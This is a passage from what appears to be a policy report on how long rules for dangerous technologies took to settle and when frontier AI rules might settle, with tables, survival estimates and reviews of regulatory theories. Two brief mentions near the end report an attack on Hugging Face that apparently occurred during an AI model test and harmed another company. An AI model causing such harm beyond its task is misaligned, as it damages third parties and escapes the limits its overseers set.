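|---|---|---|---|
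| First binding rule: China's measures on generative AI | August 2023 | 3 years 3 months | 9 months |
| First binding United States rule: Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 3 years 5 months | 11 months |
| EU duties on general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 5 years 3 months | 2 years 9 months |
| Settlement | None by December 2026 | At least 6 years 7 months | At least 4 years 1 month |

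China's rule on synthetic media, which already covered generated text, took effect in January 2023. Counting it as the first binding rule would shorten the interval by seven months.

The EU has the strongest claim to a settled regime. It has amended its Act only once, mainly to postpone duties, and kept its categories. But the Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months, and the high-risk duties do not yet apply. American rules have not settled. The federal government revoked its reporting rule after 15 months, then adopted a voluntary scheme that defines the models it covers differently. The technology's name is also unsettled. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and told officials to draft a legal definition of the new term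 within 60 days.

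## What the cases share, where they differ and what explains the timing

The rules for frontier AI have not settled more than six years after GPT-3, and a wait this long is common. In most of the eight cases, governments wrote a first binding rule within a few years but took decades to develop categories and institutions that lasted.

### The dates side by side

Chemical and biological weapons have separate rows because separate treaties cover them. Mirror life has no row because nobody has made a mirror organism, so there is no date to count from. A plus sign marks rules that had not settled by the end of 2026. Intervals are based on months where possible, so some differ by a year from the gap between the dates shown.

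| Case | Start | First binding rule | Years | Settlement | Years | Early decision with the clearest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (US law, then treaty) | 1939 | 1946 | 7 | 1970 | 31 | Publishing the physics of fission |
| Civil reactors (US) | 1951 | 1956 | 4 | 1975 | 23 | The Navy's choice of light water |
| Chemical weapons (treaty) | 1915 | 1997 | 82 | 1997 | 82 | Making weapons from industrial chemicals |
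| Biological weapons (treaty) | 1949 | 1975 | 26 | 1975 | 26 | None clear |
| Recombinant DNA (US laboratories) | 1972 | 1976 | 4 | 1976 | 4 | Grading experiments by hazard |
| Public cryptography (US exports) | 1976 | Before 1976 | 0 | 2000 | 23 | Publishing public-key methods |
| Enhanced pathogens (US) | 2011 | 2012 | Under 1 | None | 15+ | The 2004 list of dangerous outcomes |
| Autonomous weapons (US, then talks) | 1980 | 2012 | 32 | None | 46+ | None clear |
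| Frontier AI (any country) | 2020 | 2023 | 3 | None | 6+ | Measuring models by computation |

The rows describe different kinds of rules. Recombinant DNA looks fastest because its row covers only American laboratories. European rules for releasing or selling modified organisms took more than 17 years to settle. The reactor row also covers only American rules, and the international safety rules took 45 years to settle.

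The median wait for a first binding rule is 4 years. The three longest waits were all for rules on weapons. Congress acted much faster on nuclear weapons, but it wanted to keep the bomb secret, not give it up.

A quick first rule is a poor guide to when the rules will settle. For recombinant DNA, chemical weapons and biological weapons, the first binding rule was also the one that lasted. For nuclear weapons, reactors and cryptography, the lasting rule came about two decades or more after the first binding one. American officials had a rule for enhanced pathogens within six months and were still replacing it 15 years later.

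### Counting the cases that have not settled

The rules in the six settled cases took a median of 24.5 years to settle. This figure leaves out the unsettled cases, which biases it towards rules that settled quickly. If three technologies appeared in 2010 and their rules took 5, 20 and 40 years to settle, averaging only the settled cases in 2026 would give 5 years, although the true average is about 22.

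When the rules for a technology have not settled, the time elapsed so far is the minimum they will take. Autonomous weapons have already taken longer than every settled case except chemical weapons. Enhanced pathogens and AI are harder to rank. The median for all nine cases would be 23 years if the rules for both settled tomorrow, and 31 years if both took longer than nuclear weapons did.

Statisticians often use the Kaplan-Meier method for such data, for instance when some patients are still alive at the end of a medical trial. Each time a case settles, they work out what share of the cases still under observation remain unsettled, then multiply these shares together. Here, eight of the nine cases remained unsettled after recombinant DNA's 4 years. AI and enhanced pathogens then leave the count, because nobody has observed them for longer than 6 and 15 years. Of the six that remain, four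 were unsettled after 23 years, and three of those four after 26:

8/9 × 4/6 × 3/4 ≈ 0.44

The result first falls below one half at 26 years, so that is the estimated median.

The answer also depends on the choice of dates. The next table uses the main alternative dates from each case, first for the start and then for the settlement. It leaves out the unsettled cases because they have no settlement date.

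| Case | Years, main dates | Years, rival start | Years, rival settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 31 | 25 (Hiroshima) | 56 (treaty extended, 1995) |
| Civil reactors | 23 | 17 (Shippingport) | 4 (licensing rules, 1956) |
| Chemical weapons | 82 | 82 (no rival) | 13 (Geneva Protocol, 1928) |
| Biological weapons | 26 | 99 (Koch's experiment) | 21 before the start (Geneva Protocol) |
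| Recombinant DNA | 4 | 3 (bacterial copying) | About 9 (looser limits, early 1980s) |
| Public cryptography | 23 | 22 (RSA) | 20 (move to Commerce, 1996) |
| Median | 24.5 | 23.5 | About 11 |

The alternative start dates change one interval by 73 years but the median by only one year. The alternative settlement dates cut the median by more than half. So "about 25 years" is a fair summary only under the definition of settlement used here.

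### What became of the early decisions

Several early decisions mattered because they created or removed a point at which governments could control a technology. Once the ideas were public, governments could control only materials in the nuclear case and only products in cryptography. By 1925, industrial chemistry was so widespread that governments could ban little except the use of gas. These early decisions narrowed lawmakers' choices but did not determine when lawmakers would act.

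Researchers more often supplied the categories used in law, as they did for recombinant DNA, the chemical treaty's lists, enhanced pathogens and frontier AI. Reactor engineers did the same for the rules on emergency cooling. The choice of light-water reactors is also the best example of a decision that gave investors and customers a reason to protect it.

Some early decisions did not last or made little difference. In 2000, American officials stopped using key length as their main test for encryption exports. The influenza researchers' pause of 2012 ended with both papers published. The physicists' silence about graphite probably did not change the German project. For autonomous weapons, neither the researchers' open letter nor one programmer's decision to quit had a visible effect on the rules. The Biological Weapons Convention lists no organisms, so it reflects little of what biologists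 had chosen to study.

Researchers rarely restrain themselves, according to Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*. Loke started with 20 possible examples, spent an hour or two on each, and kept six that seemed similar enough to AI. The two most successful were the physicists' secrecy of 1939–40 and Asilomar. Loke concludes that such efforts are more likely when the danger is obvious, the field is small, and respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support them. The threat of government regulation also helps, although it seems to have played no part in the physicists' case. The later warning about mirror life partly contradicts Loke's point about obvious danger, because the scientists acted on analysis, without an accident or an alarming experiment.

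Loke also found that governments usually turn researchers' rules into official ones. The official version can be weaker, as happened with made-to-order DNA. Four companies controlled 80% of that market, and large pharmaceutical customers pressed the manufacturers to screen orders and buyers. After the manufacturers had agreed on two sets of standards, the US health department published its own document, which was weaker than either.

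### Rabitz's theory of shallow and late agreements

Rabitz's claim that rules harden in layers is the last step of a longer argument about international rules. It begins with technologies that only a few countries have. Those countries receive most of the benefits while others share the risks, so the two groups want different rules. Countries with advanced space programmes, for example, prefer rules that let them profit from space, while those without want a share. Governments also do not know how well a new technology will work, what harm it may do or whether it will be profitable, so they disagree about what a treaty would be worth and settle for declarations and guidelines.

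Both problems ease with time as other countries buy or copy the technology and everyone learns from experience. Stronger agreements become possible, but by then industries and ministries have formed around the technology and early guidelines are in place. Changing course would be expensive, so governments make the existing rules binding without changing most of their content.

Rabitz uses synthetic biology, the design and re-engineering of living things, to illustrate the early stage. A few industrialised countries and China do most of the research, and the international rules are mostly non-binding. His example of the late stage is nuclear power, which 32 countries used in 2024, and he takes the modest changes after Chernobyl as a sign of strong lock-in. But this requires him to compare the actual treaties with better ones that governments might have written, which nobody can observe. He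 also lists binding conventions from 1960 and 1963 on liability for nuclear accidents. Few countries had power reactors then, so the theory would predict only non-binding guidelines.

The best new tests are the weapons treaties and the export controls on encryption, since the theory concerns agreements between governments.

Autonomous weapons fit the first half well, because the 2019 principles are not binding and governments' positions follow their military interests. But cheap drones have since spread the capacity to many armies. This seems to have made agreement harder, because more governments now have weapons they might have to give up.

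The nuclear case partly fits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the Soviets had caught up, as the theory would predict, but they wanted the treaty to stop other countries from catching up too.

Chemical and biological weapons do not fit the lock-in pattern, because the treaties on both went beyond the earlier ban on use. Lock-in should have been especially strong for chemical weapons, since the chemical industry was huge by 1993 and two governments held large stockpiles. Cryptography does not fit either, because its export rules loosened as the technology matured.

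Lock-in seems to work differently when a government owns the technology. A government that no longer wants its stockpile can destroy it without ruining an industry, whereas a safety treaty that closed old reactors would cost power companies and their customers money. California's AI law follows the predicted pattern, but the theory doesn't cover it because it is the law of a single US state.

### Leung's three phases

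Leung studies how relations between the state, firms, and researchers at universities and non-profit institutions change within one country, the United States. In the first phase, emergence, the state pays for research whose commercial value is still unclear, and these researchers make most of the advances.

In the next phase, commercialisation, firms provide more of the money and turn the research into products, and officials begin to worry about foreign rivals and misuse. In the last phase, consolidation, a few firms dominate the market and come into conflict with the state. A well-publicised failure or misuse often starts this phase, and the public alarm makes it easier for officials to regulate. Researchers lose influence across these phases because discovery matters less than product development, firms fund them, and new laws restrict their work.

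Recombinant DNA supports the claim about influence but not Leung's account of when regulation comes. Scientists designed the rules before the commercial phase began. Leung dates the last phase of biotechnology from 2001, but the rules for laboratories and products had settled on both sides of the Atlantic by then.

Cryptography fits the model better. She places the 1990s in the last phase, and the export rules settled in 2000 after years of pressure from companies. But academic cryptographers mostly sided with the firms against the state, whereas in the model, researchers clash with firms over ethics.

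Leung herself reports such mismatches. The model fitted aerospace worst, partly because the government remained the industry's essential customer. She also refined the model while studying the three industries, so its fit with them is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a fourth industry would be.

In 2019 she predicted that AI researchers would lose political influence. By her definition, this looks right so far, because companies supplied much of the content of the first AI laws. But employees of those companies did the research behind the compute threshold, so it might be more accurate to say that influential researchers moved into firms.

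### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Neither theory deals much with how governments check that others are keeping an agreement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists whose work Rabitz cites, focus their theory on this. An arms treaty needs enough inspection to catch cheats, but inspectors may also learn secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, and a close look reveals more secrets when armies and industries use the technology widely.

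| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: best prospects for a treaty | Warships: treaties that rely on spying or limited inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspection | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no treaties |

Satellites moved from one corner of this table to the opposite corner. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence could usually work out what a Soviet satellite was for. In 1967 governments agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, even though no inspectors would check. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and companies relied on satellites for many more tasks. Three rounds of American–Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

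Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies in this way and found that most of the evidence supported their argument. Nuclear weapons fit well, since an inspector at a power station learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Autonomous weapons also fit, to the extent that they resemble drones.

Biological weapons fit the theory less well. They belong to the category where it predicts treaties will fail, yet governments signed one in 1972. Vaynman and Volpe count that treaty as support for their theory because it has no means of verification. That seems too generous, although the theory does explain why the treaty doesn't provide for inspectors.

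The theory is less useful for explaining timing. It puts chemical weapons in the same category for the whole period since 1850, so it cannot explain why a treaty with inspectors came in 1993 and not in 1925. The Soviet Union's acceptance of inspections on its territory in the late 1980s explains the timing better.

### Disasters, funders, visible plants and rivals

Disasters seem to speed up the first rules. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act a year after Hiroshima, and governments adopted two conventions within months of Chernobyl. But none of the six settlements came soon after a disaster. The closest case is the chemical treaty, which followed Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s but was already under negotiation when they happened.

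Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident. He could not tell whether such events cause opposition or mainly give existing opponents a good example. Covid-19 made the American rules on enhanced pathogens less stable because people disagreed about where the virus came from.

Having a single funder explains well why the first rules for recombinant DNA and enhanced pathogens came quickly. But only the recombinant DNA regime lasted, so having a single funder cannot explain why rules settle.

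Large, visible facilities make rules easier to enforce. Vermeer found that effective regimes tend to concentrate on physical assets, which officials can monitor more easily than knowledge or software. Korzekwa points out that anyone can see a nuclear power plant being built, while a data centre training an AI model may look the same as one updating a search engine. But visibility does not explain when the rules settled, because those for recombinant DNA settled fastest even though its laboratories looked like any others.

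Great-power rivalry explains the timing of the treaties better than any other factor here. The nuclear, biological and chemical treaties all had to wait until Washington and Moscow wanted similar terms, and Russia's objections have held up the talks on autonomous weapons. But this explanation is nearly circular, because a treaty needs its main parties to agree. It also doesn't cover domestic law, such as the United States' rules for reactors, which took 23 years to settle.

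Industry's wish for uniform rules helped the chemical treaty but explains little in the other cases. Biotechnology companies distrusted inspectors, and American software companies mainly wanted fewer limits.

How soon the first binding rule arrives seems to depend on whether one body can impose it alone. A funder or a legislature can act in a few years, whereas rival governments may take decades to agree. Whether the rules then settle depends more on whether those who could reopen them prefer to keep them. By the late 1970s most biologists could accept the NIH guidelines. The nuclear powers kept their arsenals under the 1970 treaty, and software companies got most of what they wanted in 2000. Nobody has yet offered comparable terms on enhanced pathogens or autonomous weapons. This explanation fits the cases in the table, but satisfaction with the rules is much easier to see in hindsight than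 to measure beforehand.

### A small and famous sample

Nine cases are not enough to separate this many explanations, because several causes usually acted together in each case. Recombinant DNA had a small field, a single funder, respected leaders and a danger that faded. Any of these might explain why its rules settled in four years.

The cases are also famous, which is why writers keep choosing them. Vermeer picked nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) used stricter criteria, looking for people who had acted about 15 years or more before a new kind of danger, while most scientists were unconcerned. The four examples it lists as fitting reasonably well all concern nuclear weapons. Three were Szilard's work, and the other is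 a novel by H. G. Wells.

The cases are also not independent of one another. American officials wanted the kind of control over cryptography that they claimed over atomic secrets, and Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those of biology laboratories. If people copied a rule from an earlier case, its success in both cases is not two separate pieces of evidence. Most of the rows also depend on American law, so they may reflect how Congress and federal agencies work as much as the technologies themselves.

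The table probably overstates how often dangerous technologies lead to long struggles over rules. It includes none that worried experts for a few years and then needed no special rules, and few historians study such technologies. Loke mentions nanotechnology, where attempts at self-governance failed and no obvious danger had appeared.

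## When rules for advanced AI may settle, and whether to write them early

The simplest way to forecast when AI rules will settle is to take the time an earlier technology's rules took and add it to a start date for AI. American rules for recombinant DNA products settled about 13 years after the first experiments, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed the discovery of fission by about 30 years. AI's start date could be 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet easily beat its rivals in an image-recognition contest, or 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Counting from 2012, the rules would settle in about 2025 or 2042, and counting from 2022 moves those dates to 2035 or 2052.

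These answers span 27 years, and the earliest date has already passed without a settlement. They also address different questions, because the short interval is for one country's product rules and the long one is for a treaty.

### The same sum with every settled case

The next table uses all six settled cases and adds 2020, the year of GPT-3 and this report's main start date for AI.

| Case | Years to settle | From 2012 | From 2020 | From 2022 |
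|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (US laboratories) | 4 | 2016 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Civil reactors, public cryptography | 23 | 2035 | 2043 | 2045 |
| Biological weapons | 26 | 2038 | 2046 | 2048 |
| Nuclear weapons | 31 | 2043 | 2051 | 2053 |
| Chemical weapons | 82 | 2094 | 2102 | 2104 |

The rules for AI have already stayed unsettled for longer than those for recombinant DNA did. Among the cases that stayed unsettled for longer than AI has so far, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share still unsettled after 26 years is 4/6 × 3/4, or one half. Counting from GPT-3 in 2020, this suggests a median settling date of 2046.

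Taken literally, the same method gives AI rules no chance of settling before 2043, but only because none of the six cases took between 5 and 22 years. The definition of settlement matters even more. With the alternative settlement dates for each case, the median interval was about 11 years, which would have AI rules settling in 2031. The table is some evidence against a settlement in the next year or two, since five of the six cases took more than 20 years, but it does not support a more precise forecast.

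### Eight doublings in three years

Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for a technology that changes this quickly. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, estimates each model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026:

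16 hours ÷ 3.5 minutes ≈ 274 ≈ 2^8.1

That is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months. METR revised its method between the two figures, which lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%, but that is only about a third of a doubling. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true number of doublings could be higher.

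The EU's AI Act took three years and four months to go from proposal to entry into force, slightly longer than those eight doublings. The Commission gained its first powers to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models two years and eight months after negotiators reached agreement, which is about seven doublings at the same pace. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the pace held, models would go through another eight doublings before the states could act again.

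A doubling in task length does not mean that danger has doubled, though, and some rules stay useful longer than others. After American officials set a 40-bit limit on encryption exports in 1992, computers roughly doubled in speed three or four times in six years. Each doubling halved the time needed to break a key, so the permitted products protected their buyers less and less. A compute threshold can become outdated similarly, but a duty to report serious incidents could stay useful through many doublings because it does not depend on how long a task a model can manage.

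### Where the nuclear comparison holds

The time rules took to settle for past technologies is a guide to AI only if the causes of delay are similar. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them by subject into the technology's early years, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

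Researchers were most optimistic about domestic safety. Some propose requiring AI developers to show in advance that they will keep risks below a set level, as nuclear plant owners must. Others would adopt the nuclear industry's incident reporting, or its system of making operators liable for accidents and requiring them to carry insurance.

Proposals for an AI version of the IAEA met more criticism. Inspectors can account for uranium more easily than software, private companies lead AI development, and governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Several researchers therefore propose controlling advanced chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues favour this approach but point out that chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect, and that the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear equivalent.

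Hatz defends the comparison despite these differences because it can supply useful concepts, help people avoid past failures and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear weapons. This is a reasonable defence of the research she reviewed, but not of using the comparison to forecast dates, which requires a close resemblance. Her sample may also favour the comparison, since she left out works that made no recommendations for AI.

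The earlier works in her review mostly compared AI with the 1940s, when scientists were trying to control a new discovery, while more recent ones compare it with the later period of inspections and treaties. She also warns that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

Writing for RAND, Vermeer compares four technologies with different kinds of AI. An international system like the nuclear one may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and use, and dependent on equipment that officials can monitor. He uses the internet as a model for AI with minimal risks. For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, he suggests the approach taken to genetic engineering and advises caution about copying the rules for encryption.

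If he is right, rules for different kinds of AI could settle decades apart. A system can also move from one kind to another. For example, a model that is very expensive to train can become widely accessible once someone publishes its weights, and rules based on large data centres would then miss most of the people using it.

### Reasons to expect an earlier or later date

Researchers and company leaders warned of possible AI catastrophes before any had happened, and governments wrote the first binding rules about three years after GPT-3. But physicists' early warnings about the atomic bomb did little to speed up the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

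Few companies can afford the largest training runs, so officials know whom to regulate. The biologists who followed the 1974 moratorium were also a small group. But AI companies have far more money at stake than those biologists did, and technology companies have already weakened several bills. AI companies also have a reason to want lasting rules, and would probably defend a federal law that set the single national standard they have asked for. The FRONTIER Act may not set one, because its Democratic co-author now wants stricter state laws to stay in force.

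Governments can also use the regulators and laws they already have. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) counts more than 500 regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI at the US federal level alone. Existing powers helped governments respond quickly to ChatGPT, but they are a weaker reason to expect the rules to settle early, because agencies with overlapping powers still have to work out which of them will lead.

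Rivalry and copying both suggest that the rules will settle later. The United States and China each have reason to fear that the other would gain from a pause, much as Washington and Moscow did in 1946. Other developers can catch up quickly, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model. Officials may write rules for a few leading companies and find two years later that many more can build the same thing.

The best reason to expect the rules to settle late is that the technology keeps changing, and rules settle only when their categories last. The American government has already replaced a compute threshold with a test of cyber ability. A law can avoid this problem if its categories are broad enough, but then companies have to guess what it covers. The Biological Weapons Convention took this approach by naming no organisms.

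The arguments that rules will settle early apply mostly to domestic law, while rivalry between countries matters most for treaties. The EU's rules may already have settled, if the AI Act's categories survive the next few years. A treaty with inspections that bound both the United States and China by 2035 would be very quick compared with the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

### Forecasts of a treaty and a federal law

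In a 2025 study summarised by Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean and see a benefit in restraint.

On 18 November 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring predicted that the new Democratic majorities in Congress would probably press for legislation on frontier AI, but said divided government made the scope and timing of any law uncertain. It thought the outgoing Congress might restrict exports of AI chips first. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues wrote that the states might move faster than Congress. None of these forecasts includes a year or a probability, so their accuracy will be hard to judge later.

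The seat counts support the caution about Congress. Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a presidential veto. Democrats face fewer obstacles in the states, where they took full control of six more governments in November. State legislatures had already enacted 131 AI bills in 2025, according to a technology trade group's count reported by Broadband Breakfast.

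### Soft law, waiting and preparation

Governments have to decide what to do before anyone knows which rules will last. Marchant, who described the pacing problem, prefers soft law because it is easy to try, change and abandon. In a 2021 article for the Carnegie Council, he recalls hearing, about 15 years earlier, that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. The United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology when he wrote the article. He does not want to leave everything to companies. He found that governments had set up more of the AI programmes in his database than any other kind of body had.

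Marchant thinks soft law works best when people see it as legitimate and when somebody, such as a journal editor or an insurer, can penalise those who ignore it. He also identifies a serious problem with relying on it for AI. Companies have good reason to follow guidelines that make their products work together or improve their reputations, but some AI guidelines would cost them profits. The Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks were intolerable is an example, because a company would be most tempted to break it when the model was most valuable.

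Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that governments should often wait. He borrows from finance the idea of a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. Suppose an AI product is equally likely to prove harmless or harmful, and a rule would cost $4 billion if it proved harmless and bring a net benefit of $6 billion if it proved harmful. Passing the rule now is worth $1 billion on average. If waiting a year would reveal whether the product is harmful, legislators could pass the rule only if it was needed, which is worth $3 billion on average. Waiting is therefore better, unless a harmful product would do more than $4 billion of damage during that year.

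This example assumes that legislators cannot easily repeal a bad rule, that a year is long enough to learn the answer, and that the harm can be repaired. Rinehart replies to critics that existing law offers protection in the meantime, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". The second reply is hard to accept because detecting an irreversible disaster comes too late, which is why RAND wants governments to act before anyone makes a mirror organism. Companies and customers also come to depend on a technology while officials wait, so the option to regulate may lose value.

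Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, goes further than Rinehart. In *Law Proofing the Future*, he argues that the ordinary law of injury, contract and crime can handle most new technologies, since fraud committed with AI is still fraud. He doubts that legislators can gather the detailed knowledge that good technology rules require. He also expects large companies to shape the rules in their own favour, and agencies to become so burdened by procedure that they stop updating the rules. One of his examples is a Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the main platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small competitor, said it lacked the means to comply.

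The Delaney Clause, which Congress left in place for decades after scientists saw its flaws, supports Dickinson's concern about early rules. But courts mostly act after somebody has been harmed, and they cannot make a company pay more than it has. Old laws can also fit new technologies badly, as when American officials regulated public cryptography for twenty years under a category meant for military code machines. Dickinson accepts some new law if it is rare, modest and general.

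In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock also want to keep options open, but they think governments have to spend money to do so. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that nobody yet knows the best way to govern it, and that agencies take a long time to build. They therefore argue that governments should protect whistleblowers, share information with allies, develop the ability to test models before release, and require companies to report on their most advanced systems. They also want governments to write definitions that officials can update faster than they could amend a statute.

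The nuclear cases support the point about long preparation, since the IAEA had inspectors before the Non-Proliferation Treaty and guidelines on accidents before Chernobyl.

Winter and Bullock say their measures would place negligible burdens on AI companies. That claim is doubtful for compulsory testing, which could delay a release. Dickinson's worry about industry influence also applies, since the new agencies would depend on companies for much of their information. Experts may also disagree, as they did over the American rules for enhanced pathogens.

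### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Two economic models reach nearly opposite conclusions about how fast society should adopt AI, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of its harms. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. Some industries could not then switch back, and the damage would be greater the more capable the technology had become. People learn about the danger by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

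An industry should switch when:

gain from switching now > p × r × s × loss if stuck

Here p is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, r is the yearly rate at which any danger would become apparent, and s is the chance that the industry could not switch back. In the paper's main example, p starts at 20%, r is 5% and s is 50%. If nothing goes wrong, p falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The industries with the least potential for damage switch to the new technology first, and full adoption takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year.

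If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement slows adoption because the damage grows along with the technology, and Acemoglu and Lensman discount future gains and losses by only 4% a year. For an industry where the damage would be three times its output, their formula puts the loss from being stuck with the technology at about 193 years of current output with 2.6% growth, and about 1,050 years with 3.8%. A short delay gives up relatively little when most of the benefits are far in the future.

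The figure of 60 years therefore depends heavily on growth being close to the discount rate. If the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse, and that trying the technology in a few industries might be worthwhile if people learn from early use how to use it safely.

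In the model, private firms adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each industry would correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the harms to set it. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen, which resembles the EU's stricter duties for high-risk uses.

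Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harm only by using AI, and that more use makes discovery more likely. His model has two periods. Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, harmful AI also does damage of 4, and the chance that AI is harmful is 30%. The first period then has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But it also reveals whether AI is harmful, so people continue only if it is safe. The second period is therefore worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 on average. The total is 0.5, so adopting AI is worthwhile even though the first period alone brings an expected loss.

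If people cannot give AI up, however, the second period brings another expected loss of 0.2, and full adoption makes society worse off. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, a government optimistic about AI should slow down, while a mildly pessimistic one may still allow a little use in order to learn. If researchers can discover the harms in a laboratory, society doesn't need to hurry adoption to learn about them.

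Gans mainly considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyber attacks, and his model gives the damage a fixed size. It offers little guidance on a disaster after which nobody could change course. His model of two competing technologies has the same limit. Gans finds in that model that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than early restrictions, because the prospect of paying influences what they research and adopt. That influence is much weaker if the harm could exceed everything they own.

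Developers can discover some dangers of AI without releasing a model widely. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during a test, although that test harmed another company. But laboratory tests are unlikely to show how AI will affect wages, or what years of using it will do to schoolchildren. The case for early rules is therefore stronger for cyber attacks and biological weapons, which evaluators can partly test for and whose damage may be permanent. For jobs and education, governments may have to learn from use, though Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that schools could easily give the technology up if it proved harmful.
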